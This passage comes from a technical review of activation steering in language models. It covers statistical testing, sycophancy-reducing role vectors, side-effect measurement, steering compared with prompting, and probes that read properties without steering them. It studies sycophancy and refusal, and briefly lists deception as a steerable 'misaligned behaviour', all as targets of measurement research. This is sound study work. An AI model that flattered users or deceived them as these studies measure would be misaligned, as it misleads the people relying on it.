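A simple remedy is to average the replies to each prompt, subtract the average without steering, and compute the interval from the 50 differences. Another is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 50 prompts with replacement, keeps all the replies to each, and measures how much the result varies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports the average change over 20 held-out prompts with its standard error, along with the number of prompts on which sycophancy rose and the number on which it fell, which helps show whether a few prompts produced the whole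 effect.

Sometimes prompts come in groups. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) asks 20 questions about each of 12 pairs of personas and computes its p-values from the 12 pairs, because the particular traits of a pair affect the results on all of its questions.

Repeating an experiment with new random splits doesn't create new data. Cui and Chen run 15 trials per task and apply a t-test to the results. With their train-test ratio, any two random test sets share about a fifth of their questions, and the training sets overlap even more. The trials are therefore not independent, and the p-values are probably too small.

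### Testing role vectors against sycophancy

Kelkar and colleagues followed most of this advice when they compared ready-made role vectors with a CAA sycophancy vector. They computed the CAA vector from about 2,000 question pairs from two surveys, one of political views and one of researchers' opinions. The role vectors came from a public library built without sycophancy data. They tested the vectors on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion. They presented each question with its answers in both orders, because Gemma is strongly biased towards option A.

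The researchers took the layer from the library and tuned only the strength. They used half of the questions for tuning and half for testing, and kept both orders of a question in the same half. For each vector, they chose the strength at which its effect differed most, in the predicted direction, from the average effect of ten random vectors. They repeated this with five random seeds and used the most common choice, unchanged, for three test runs.

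The table shows how much each vector changed the log-probability of the sycophantic answer minus that of the other answer. Without steering, this difference was 1.01 for Gemma and 3.00 for Qwen. The ± figures are standard deviations across the ten random vectors.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
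| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −1.10 ± 0.83 |

The four steering vectors reduced sycophancy significantly in all three test runs on both models, after a Holm correction for multiple tests. Without a correction, 11 independent tests of useless vectors would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 43% of the time. Holm's method compares the smallest of the 11 p-values with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

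However, these tests compare each vector with no steering, and on Qwen a random vector might also do better than no steering. In Gemma, the three roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors. In Qwen, they were only 1.0 to 1.7 beyond it, and the CAA vector's effect was about 1.0 beyond the average for its own set of random vectors. The evidence that the direction matters is good for Gemma and weak for Qwen. Testing more random vectors would give a better estimate of their spread, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the role vectors have clearly larger effects.

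The tuning and test data also overlapped. They were separate within each seed, but the final strength depended on several seeds, so 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test set had appeared in another seed's tuning set. Kelkar and colleagues disclose this but have not measured its effect. It is probably small, because those questions could influence only the choice among eight strengths. Recomputing the results without them would show whether it is. The three test sets also overlap with one another, since each contains half of the same 300 questions, so three significant results are weaker evidence than three independent experiments.

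The choice of which results to highlight is a greater concern. The main analysis leaves out 4 of the 11 vectors tested, and an appendix reports them. Two of these, the scientist and contrarian vectors, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added, but in Qwen they reduced it when subtracted. Leaving them out makes it seem more likely that steering towards any critical role reduces sycophancy.

### Testing a judgement direction in other answer formats

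A direction meant to represent "this answer is correct" may only represent the word "Yes". Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested this by changing the format of the model's judgments. A model first answered a question, then judged whether its answer was correct. The researchers computed a class-mean direction from correct and incorrect answers while the model gave its judgments as Yes or No. They then fixed the direction, its sign and its scale, and added it while the model gave its judgments as letters.

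The experiment covered 14 combinations of four models and four datasets. The researchers added the direction three-quarters of the way through each model and measured how much the logit for "correct" minus the logit for "incorrect" changed per standard deviation of steering.

| Answer format | Judgement direction | Shuffled labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes means correct | 2.39 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
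| A means correct | 1.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| B means correct | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

The effect was positive in all 14 combinations for the first two formats and in 13 of 14 for the third. There is no obvious reason for a direction that merely favoured "Yes" to affect the letters, and one that favoured A would have a negative effect when B means correct. The control figures are averages, so positive and negative effects can cancel, and the spread of the control effects would be more informative.

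The two letter formats also give a rough estimate of how much the direction favours a letter. If s is the effect on the judgement and l is the preference for A, then s + l = 1.30 and s − l = 0.46, so s = 0.88 and l = 0.42. Halfway through the models, the effects were 0.61 and 0.49, so l was only 0.06. Nine-tenths of the way through, the effect was negative when B meant correct. The direction therefore influences the judgement in the middle layers, but near the output its effect depends on the answer format.

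The models' actual verdicts changed modestly. Moving the steering from one standard deviation against the direction to one along it raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points when the answer options were Yes and No, and by 4.3 and 2.7 points when they were letters.

Jang and colleagues also used the direction to read judgements, keeping all versions of a question in the same cross-validation group. The direction worked almost as well with letters, but its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*. To find the cause, they compared activations for the same input under different instructions and found the directions, typically about eight, along which the activations changed. Projecting these out of the judgement direction raised the AUROC to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a direction computed for the negated question.

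The researchers found those eight directions without using the negated correctness question, although they did use negated questions from two other tasks. They also wrote down their predictions before testing a fifth model, Gemma 2 9B, where the correction raised the AUROC from 0.545 to 0.798. They steered only with the original direction, so it is unknown whether the corrected one would steer better.

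## Measuring behaviour, side effects and transfer to new settings

Even on clean test data, the same vector can look strong or useless depending on what the researcher measures. Most studies score the target behaviour by the logits of two answer tokens, by how often the model gives the target answer, or by a judge model's rating of free text.

### From answer logits to free text

On a multiple-choice question, the logit difference is

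logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

If the model can only give one of these two answers, the logistic function turns this difference into the probability of the first. Suppose steering has these effects on three questions:

| Question | Logit difference | Probability of target answer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 → −1 | 0.05 → 0.27 | unchanged |
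| 2 | −0.2 → 0.2 | 0.45 → 0.55 | changes to target |
| 3 | 4 → 6 | 0.98 → 1.00 | unchanged |

The average logit difference rises by 1.47, the average probability rises by 11 percentage points, and the share of target answers rises from one third to two thirds. Only one answer changes, and it is the one with the smallest change in logits.

The logit difference needs no sampling and picks up small effects, which makes it useful for comparing layers. Tan and colleagues prefer it to the probability because it should change more nearly in proportion to the steering strength. But it leaves out every other token, so if a strong vector makes the model likely to write something other than A or B, the difference can rise while both letters become very unlikely. Checking that the letters are still the two most likely tokens would reveal this. The answer rate is closer to what a user sees, but it misses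 any shift too small to change the answer.

Neither measure covers free text, and Gao and colleagues' results for refusal and sycophancy show that the two can conflict. A judge model can score whole replies, but the score depends on the judge's instructions and how the judge handles damaged text.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 3 on 60 questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 40. The average gain is 1, even though the vector made the behaviour less likely on 40% of the questions. Opposing changes can also cancel out in an answer rate. A rise from 50% to 55% may mean that 5 answers in 100 changed, or that 20 changed towards the behaviour and 15 away from it.

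Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 how common this is. They computed class-mean vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model. For each test question, they measured the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

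Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In many of the datasets with weak average effects, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the model computes the same logits every time. However, the count treats a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −2. The position of the target answer explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Braun later found that steering works better when the two classes are further apart along the class-mean direction.

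A plot of the change for every prompt shows the effect of steering best. If there is only room for a few numbers, the median and the share of prompts where the behaviour changed in the wrong direction are more informative than the mean alone.

### When broken text counts as success

Fan and colleagues give an example in which the target is "contains emojis" and the prompt asks what machine learning is. A successful reply explains machine learning and includes some emojis. An oversteered reply is a long row of emojis with no explanation, and it would pass any test that only checked for emojis. Measuring refusal has a similar problem, since a model that answers a dangerous request with gibberish has neither refused nor complied.

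One solution is to give broken text its own label. The judge in *Genesis Steering* (2026) has separate labels for gibberish and for fluent but off-topic replies, and neither counts as refusal or compliance. These replies should still count towards the total. If 80 of 100 replies are gibberish and 10 comply, the compliance rate is 10%, but leaving out the gibberish would raise it to 50%.

Another solution is to combine several scores so that a failure on one can't be offset by the others. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, have a judge rate each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

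overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. For example, a fluent reply about the Golden Gate Bridge to a question about tax scores 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33.

This protection only works if the researcher computes the harmonic mean for each reply before averaging. Suppose half of the replies express the concept but are irrelevant and garbled (2, 0, 0), and the other half are good answers without the concept (0, 2, 2). The three scores each average 1, so the harmonic mean of the averages is also 1, although no reply succeeded.

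### Checking the judge against people

A judge's errors distort results most when they are more common in steered text. Suppose no reply shows the property, but the judge wrongly finds it in 5% of normal replies and 20% of damaged ones. A vector that only damages the text then appears to make the property 15 percentage points more common. People should therefore check a sample of unsteered, well-steered and oversteered replies, and the researcher should report the judge's errors for each group.

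Human raters shouldn't know which method produced a reply. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten annotators rated three replies to each of 50 prompts, one without steering and two from different methods. The replies were unlabelled and in shuffled order. Raters also shouldn't see the judge's label. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), annotators marked whether they agreed with the judge, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful label.

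That paper also shows why a high percentage of agreement can mislead. Its two annotators agreed on 95% of the topic labels, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.43. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and these two figures imply a chance agreement of about 91%. When nearly all verdicts are the same, two people will agree most of the time without reading carefully. The judge's errors were also concentrated in certain labels. When it called a text informal, people agreed only 55% of the time.

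Other checks of judges against human annotators vary in size and strictness. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports 94% agreement with one annotator, and *MetaSteer* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.70 with one annotator on 50 replies. With only one annotator, readers can't tell whether disagreement comes from a bad judge or from a vague definition that two people would also apply differently. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used three annotators and 200 steered replies, each shown next to the unsteered one. The judge agreed with them 82% of the time on average, and between 75% and 85% for individual reasoning strategies.

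The choice of scorer can change a measured refusal rate considerably, even when two scorers agree on most replies. On 28,400 replies to harmless requests, the judge in *Genesis Steering* found refusals in 46.3%, while a search for phrases such as "I cannot help" found them in 34.4%. The two methods agreed on 85.2% of the replies. A 12-point difference between two papers' refusal rates could therefore come entirely from how they count refusals.

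### Side effects on other behaviour

Researchers often check for side effects with a test of general knowledge or reasoning. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a test can miss. The researchers steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and tested each steered model on datasets covering nine areas of behaviour.

Success is measured as the share of the remaining gap to 1.0 that steering closes, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 0.5. Side effects are measured as the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target area. If one dataset rises by 20 points and another falls by 20, the side effect is 20, whereas a plain average would give zero.

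Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on this measure, whatever the steering target. Social behaviours (such as sycophancy) and judgements about morality and politics changed the most, by more than 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 in the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved Llama's political answers to the right and Gemma 2 2B's to the left. Across the models, these shifts ranged from 25 points right to 28 points left.

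Siu and colleagues normally discard any combination of layer and steering strength that changes the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. Their squared measure of side effects also counts chance variation, so it would be useful to compare the scores with that of an unsteered model tested twice. The two methods that worked best against refusal removed the class-mean component from the activations, so their side effects may differ from those of adding a vector.

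A vector's effect can also spread to close relatives of the target. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. They then calculated

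specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the rival's vector

Instructions to use one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1. The vectors moved both scores in the same direction. In the main experiment, no setting reached a specificity of 1/12, the minimum Xu and Sun set in advance. At the higher strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical replies in a twentieth to a third of cases, depending on the model. The vectors seem mostly to represent a request to apply some ethical theory.

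Comparing the Kantian vector only with a random one would not have shown that the two framework scores move together, because the Kantian vector does increase Kantian reasoning. This failure to separate the frameworks isn't general, since the same procedure gave vectors that separated an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. The main experiment used only eight test situations and strengths of at most half the vector's natural length, but the main result held on 24 further situations, and the two scores still moved together at twice the natural length.

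### Transfer to new prompts and languages

Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors work when the prompt changes. They computed each vector with an ordinary system prompt, then added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model believes humans are watching it, one instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans."

Steering usually worked well on the same datasets under the original and changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effects were weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this because it compares only the order of the datasets, and would be 1 even if every effect halved. Steerability under the original prompt was also correlated between the two models (0.77), which suggests that it depends more on the behaviour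 and its dataset than on the model.

Vectors tended to transfer better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both, though the relationship was weak. If it holds generally, it is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

The tests by Tan and colleagues used only answer letters, so they couldn't show how steering affects text quality. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviour and text quality in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They built vectors for everyday concepts and set the steering strength using English instructions, then gave the model the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how steering changed Gemma 2 2B's scores on the 0 to 2 scales from AxBench, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. In each cell, the first number is for English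 and the second is the average for the other languages. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts the strength for each token and steers at every layer.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| Class mean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |

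When the class-mean vector was transferred, the damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled, and less than half of the overall gain remained. A researcher who measured only the concept would have concluded that the vector transfers perfectly. Transfer to a new task can be harder still, as Kocielnik and colleagues found when they moved vectors from one gambling game to another.

### AxBench and the prompting baseline

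Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts. For each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from lists of features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe each activation with a few features from a large dictionary. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it.

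In the detection task, a method had to recognise the concept in new text. The test included difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the model followed ten general instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, which went before the instruction.

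| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Class mean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The class-mean direction was the best detector by a small and statistically insignificant margin, but it steered the model much less well than a prompt did. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so high detection scores here are weak evidence that a method has found the concept itself rather than just its typical vocabulary.

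If every successful reply scored 1.5 and every other reply 0, the steering scores would correspond to success rates of about 60% for prompting and 16% for the class-mean vector. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the class-mean vector's best score barely changed (0.297 and 0.322). Five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths, so some concepts probably got a poor setting. Prompting has an advantage because it has no strength to choose, but that advantage is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

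Prompting is the natural baseline because it needs no training examples, no access to activations and no search for a layer. If an instruction gives the same behaviour with less damage, the vector has a practical advantage only if the user needs finely adjustable strength or the model ignores the instruction. Even when a prompt works better, a vector can still be useful for studying the model.

The prompt that steering is compared against has to be a serious attempt. If the vector's training examples were generated with contrasting instructions, a fair choice is to prompt the model with those same instructions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) does this with five prompts per concept and uses the same judge for both methods. With enough searching, steering matched or beat the average prompt for some concepts but remained well below it for others.

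### Two later studies with opposite results

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed class-mean vectors at layer 15 and tried strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. These are the average trait scores for four of the five categories:

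| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's general tendencies but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. This is plausible, though they steered at only one layer, and other layers might work better for public figures.

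Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. But the steering figures cover all trials, apparently including those at the highest strengths, where coherence approached zero. An average of 49 could come from half the trials scoring 88 and the other half 10. A fair comparison would use coherence at the strength a researcher would choose.

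*CLaS-Bench* (2026) reached the opposite result for the language of a reply. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and the model must answer every version in a given target language. The paper compared class-mean vectors, computed from 10 million tokens per language, with instructions such as "Respond in German". A language classifier checked each reply's language, and a judge model rated its relevance. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of replies in the right language and the average relevance.

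For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports average scores of 84.5 for class-mean vectors and 67.7 for the better of two prompts. The 32 scores it lists for each method average 81.9 for the vectors and 63.7 and 65.4 for the two prompts, but the gap is about the same size. The vectors also scored far higher than probe directions (48.6) and LDA (23.6), though they were computed from much more text.

The benchmark averages language and relevance separately, so it could reward a method whose relevant replies are in the wrong language. Let F be the share of replies in the right language and R the average relevance. If wrong-language replies count as zero, the average relevance is at least F + R − 1 and at most the smaller of F and R. Applying these bounds to the scores for each language gives at least 70 out of 100 for the class-mean vectors and at most 65 for either prompt, so the vectors still score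 higher.

The prompts may have been weaker than necessary. With English as the target, they scored only 7.1. A model that ignored the instruction and always answered in the language of the question would score about 6, since one question in 32 is in English. "Respond in English" therefore had almost no effect, yet the same kind of instruction scored 83.8 for Swahili. This suggests a problem with the prompting set-up, but leaving out English hardly changes the comparison. Prompting scored higher than the vector for Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. For Maltese, prompting scored 68.7 and the vector 15.6.

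### How far the results conflict

| | AxBench | Bas and Novak | *CLaS-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 500 mostly narrow concepts per layer | 50 traits, roles and styles | 32 languages |
| Data for each vector | 144 examples | 200 examples | 10 million tokens per language |
| Layers | two per model | one | best of many |
| Choice of strength | separate instructions | coherence averaged over all trials | best result on the benchmark |
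| Prompt | written for each concept by a language model | "You are" and a description | one short instruction |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences. The choice of language affects every word of a reply, so adding the same vector at every token suits it. A narrow concept such as a bridge has to appear where it makes sense, and repeating it everywhere ruins the answer. Personality traits also affect a whole reply, and steering and prompting scored about the same on them, which fits this pattern.

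The selection rules matter less for the language result. *CLaS-Bench* chose its layer and strength using the same results it reports, which favours steering, but a gap of more than 15 points over thousands of replies is too large to come from that alone. A more serious doubt is that a better prompt might close the gap. Running *CLaS-Bench* with the kind of prompt AxBench used, which a language model wrote separately for each target, would help to test this.

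Yang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for concepts, with 23 methods and 15 measures on the same two models. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but all of those also caused more side effects, so steering can still be useful to someone who accepts them. The result depends partly on how they weight eleven kinds of side effect, which count equally by default. They also applied every single-layer steering method at layer 20. This probably put class-mean vectors at a disadvantage, because AxBench's had scored 0.178 at that layer and 0.297 at layer 10 in the smaller model.

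### Summaries and invented facts

Summaries are a good test of steering in free text because the reader can check them against a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) had 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarise conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and tried to steer the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They computed each class-mean vector from 100 pairs of texts and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

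In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt. Asking for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27. Keeping the neutral prompt and steering the model raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective. Toxicity hardly appeared below a strength of 2, and above that the text often became repeated toxic words.

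At steering strengths above about 2, quality fell in two stages. First, the models invented facts that fitted the target, such as positive events that weren't in the article. Then they began to repeat words associated with the target. The first stage is harder to detect because an invented happy event raises the sentiment score and reads fluently. A judge that scores only sentiment and coherence would count such a summary as a success, so the judge also needs to see the source.

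Larger models kept their quality at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, which is evidence against the suggestion that larger models have a narrower usable range. However, the study relied on automatic measures, which can miss subtle invented facts.

Prompting alone had almost no effect on quality, and combining it with steering gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved the average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to get there. At the same strength, the combination could damage summaries more than steering alone, so its advantage is that it needs less steering strength for the same change in sentiment.

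## When a direction can be read but does not steer

When a probe reads a property well at some layer, it is tempting to expect that adding the same direction there will change the model's behaviour. That expectation depends on four claims:

1. The activations at this layer differ between examples with and without the property.
2. The property itself causes the difference, not something that accompanies it in the data.
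3. Later layers use the difference to produce the behaviour.
4. Adding one fixed vector to every activation does what the natural difference does.

A good score on held-out data supports only the first claim. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, names the stages separately. Weak decodability means that a probe works on new data of the same kind. Strong decodability means that the same probe still works, without retraining, after a deliberate change to the input. For instance, if a red mug was the only target in training, a probe for the target's position may just track the mug, and only the second test would reveal this. Steerability means that shifting the activation makes the model act as if the input had changed.

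The third claim fails if the model holds a copy of the information that later layers don't use. Suppose the class means differ by (10, 1) and later layers use only the second coordinate. A probe can do well with the first coordinate alone, and adding (1, 0) has no effect. The class-mean vector contains both coordinates, but a push of length 10 along it moves the second by only about 1. The opposite problem occurs when later layers use a direction for several things, so a push meant to change one disturbs the others.

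Steering may also fail because it comes too late. Liu cites experiments by Zur and colleagues in which steering stopped working once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, although its activations still encoded uncertainty. This is one reason activations read before a behaviour appears tend to make better vectors. The fourth claim fails when the right change differs between inputs, for example because the property lies along a curve or in several clusters.

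### Overthinking in medical questions

Liu's main experiment is about mistakes Llama 3.1 8B makes on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times. If at least six of the ten answers were correct, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". The definition also requires the answer to be longer than 200 tokens, but over 99% of wrong answers are, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right.

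A linear probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from two other kinds of error, wrong facts and faulty logic, with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "not overthinking" would score 66.7%. The probe found only 34% of the overthinking cases, and its balanced accuracy, the average over the two classes, was 62.3%. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports 71.6% as the balanced accuracy. The signal is weak, but it remained after controlling for answer length and for questions shared between training and test data. At the end of the prompt, balanced accuracy was only 54.4%, so most of the signal arises during the answer.

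The steering vectors mostly used a different contrast, pointing from wrong answers to correct ones. A probe for overthinking against correct answers reached 81.5%, so there was more signal for steering than the 71.6% result suggests.

Liu tried 29 configurations on the 1,273 test questions (1,175 for one group). The configurations included class-mean vectors, probe weights, steering at several layers, vectors from the end of the prompt, and projections onto small sets of directions. At a typical strength, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation. The table shows some of the results and a separate test that removed a direction instead of adding one.

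| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Class-mean vector for the kind of error detected | −0.2 and +0.2 |
| The same at three or five layers | +0.2 and −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Probe for overthinking against correct answers | −3.8 to +1.5 |
| Direction shared by all three kinds of error | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |

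None of the 29 configurations raised accuracy significantly. In 22 of them, the change was between −2.6 and +1.8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other seven lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 12.1 points, so the abstract oversimplifies in saying that all of them had about zero effect.

A single test of this size can't rule out a gain of 2 points, since its 95% interval extends about 2.6 points either way. Liu argues that 29 results near zero would be almost impossible if the true effect were 2.5 points or more. That calculation treats the tests as independent, but they share questions and many of the vectors overlap.

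The vectors did affect the model. In three conditions that Liu reran, between 38% and 56% of the answers changed. The class-mean vector at the lower strength corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. Right answers were almost twice as common as wrong ones, so the two effects cancelled out. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

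Steering a Qwen model in nine configurations changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points. On 300 science and maths questions, the targeted vector had no net effect on accuracy, and the shared direction lowered it by 7 points.

### The specificity ratio and the shared component

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs for answering. The specificity ratio measures part of this overlap. Let v be the vector for one kind of error and u the average of the vectors for all three kinds, scaled to length 1. Then

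specificity = ‖v − (v·u)u‖² / ‖v‖²

For overthinking, the squared length of the residual direction is 0.119 times that of v, so about 88% of v's squared length lies along the shared direction u. The cosine similarity between v and u is about 0.94.

The shared direction points from wrong answers towards correct ones, yet adding it cut accuracy from 65.1% to 53.0% and made the model favour one answer option. Liu interprets this as a sign that the direction is entangled with the reasoning itself. However, a vector with a similarity of 0.94 to the shared direction left accuracy almost unchanged, which this account does not easily explain. The two interventions also differed in whether the vector depended on the detected error, which may matter more than the similarity between the vectors.

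For comparison, Liu computed a refusal vector, which did steer, and found a specificity of 0.999. This comparison favours refusal because the shared direction is an average of three vectors that includes overthinking but not refusal, and unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. When Liu included refusal in the average, it still had the higher ratio, 0.851 compared with 0.335 for overthinking, but two properties are too few to show that the ratio predicts steerability.

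Removing three error directions took a classifier of the error types below chance, but the drop almost vanished when the directions were computed from separate data. The below-chance accuracy is probably an artefact. Removing directions computed from the whole dataset makes the class means exactly equal over that dataset. If a class then lies slightly above the overall mean in one part of the data, it must lie below it in the rest, so a classifier trained on one part misclassifies the other. The cross-validated result shows that the error types can still be read from other directions.

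Removing the overthinking direction while the model answered lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.010). Removing each of ten random directions, tested on 300 of the questions, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Liu notes that the model may need the direction itself or something that overlaps with it.

A small neural network trained on the same labels did better than any fixed vector. It edits each activation differently, moving overthinking activations towards the average for correct answers. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Accuracy varied by more than that between unsteered runs, so the result needs to be replicated.

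A correctness probe was useful even without steering. The model's accuracy was 5.5 points higher on the 60% of test questions whose answers the probe scored as most reliable than on the full test set.

### Wagers after open and settled losses

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less once the loss is settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes the two situations and whether the distinction affects its bets. They computed a class-mean direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, each with one open and one settled outcome. The direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including a set written by another model.

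They then added this direction at the last token of 648 gambling and investment prompts. The model had to state a wager from 1 to 1,000 francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at the four positive strengths, but it also rose by 12 francs when they subtracted the direction. Because the wager rose in both cases, the effect looks like a general disturbance. About a quarter of the prompts were left out of each comparison because they lacked a valid pair of replies.

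For a more direct test, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each situation as "realized" or "paper". The share of "realized" labels was 12.0% with the vector subtracted, 14.0% without it and 19.8% with it added. The wager tests used a direction computed only from the training pairs, but this test used one computed from all the pairs, including the test prompts. Some prompts also contained the instruction twice. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 52% despite the overlapping data, so the result is too weak to confirm that the intervention worked properly.

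The unsteered replies provide the best evidence that the model doesn't use this direction for betting. Across all prompts, wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in projection. After controlling for prompt type, this difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wager. These correlations don't depend on steering, whereas a null result from steering at one layer and one token could mean that the researchers chose the wrong place.

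### Which properties steer reliably

Braun looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would work. Using the same Llama 2 model and 36 datasets as in his convergence test, he computed each vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions. He measured the average change in the logit difference and the share of questions for which it changed in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

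One sign of whether a direction will steer is agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector v, which is the mean of those differences. If all the differences have the same length L, agreement equals ‖v‖/L. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes v shorter and agreement lower. In the most steerable datasets, the typical difference was about twice as long as v, so agreement was about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, so agreement was below about 0.25. The spread in length relative to the mean length was similar across datasets, which suggests that inconsistent direction matters more than inconsistent size.

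The other sign is separation along the class-mean line:

d′ = distance between the projected class means / √(average of the two variances)

A high d′ means the classes overlap little. Both agreement and d′ had statistically significant rank correlations with the average steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The two measures also correlated with each other.

Braun repeated the separation analysis with LDA and logistic regression, which separated the classes almost completely even in datasets where steering works poorly. However, he measured this on the same 1,000 activations he used for fitting, and with 4,096 coordinates, a linear boundary can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points. The separation therefore may not show that these behaviours are readable, which would need to be tested on held-out activations.

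The failures are unlikely to come from having too few examples. With 200 to 500 pairs, repeated samples gave almost identical vectors, even for the directions that steered badly.

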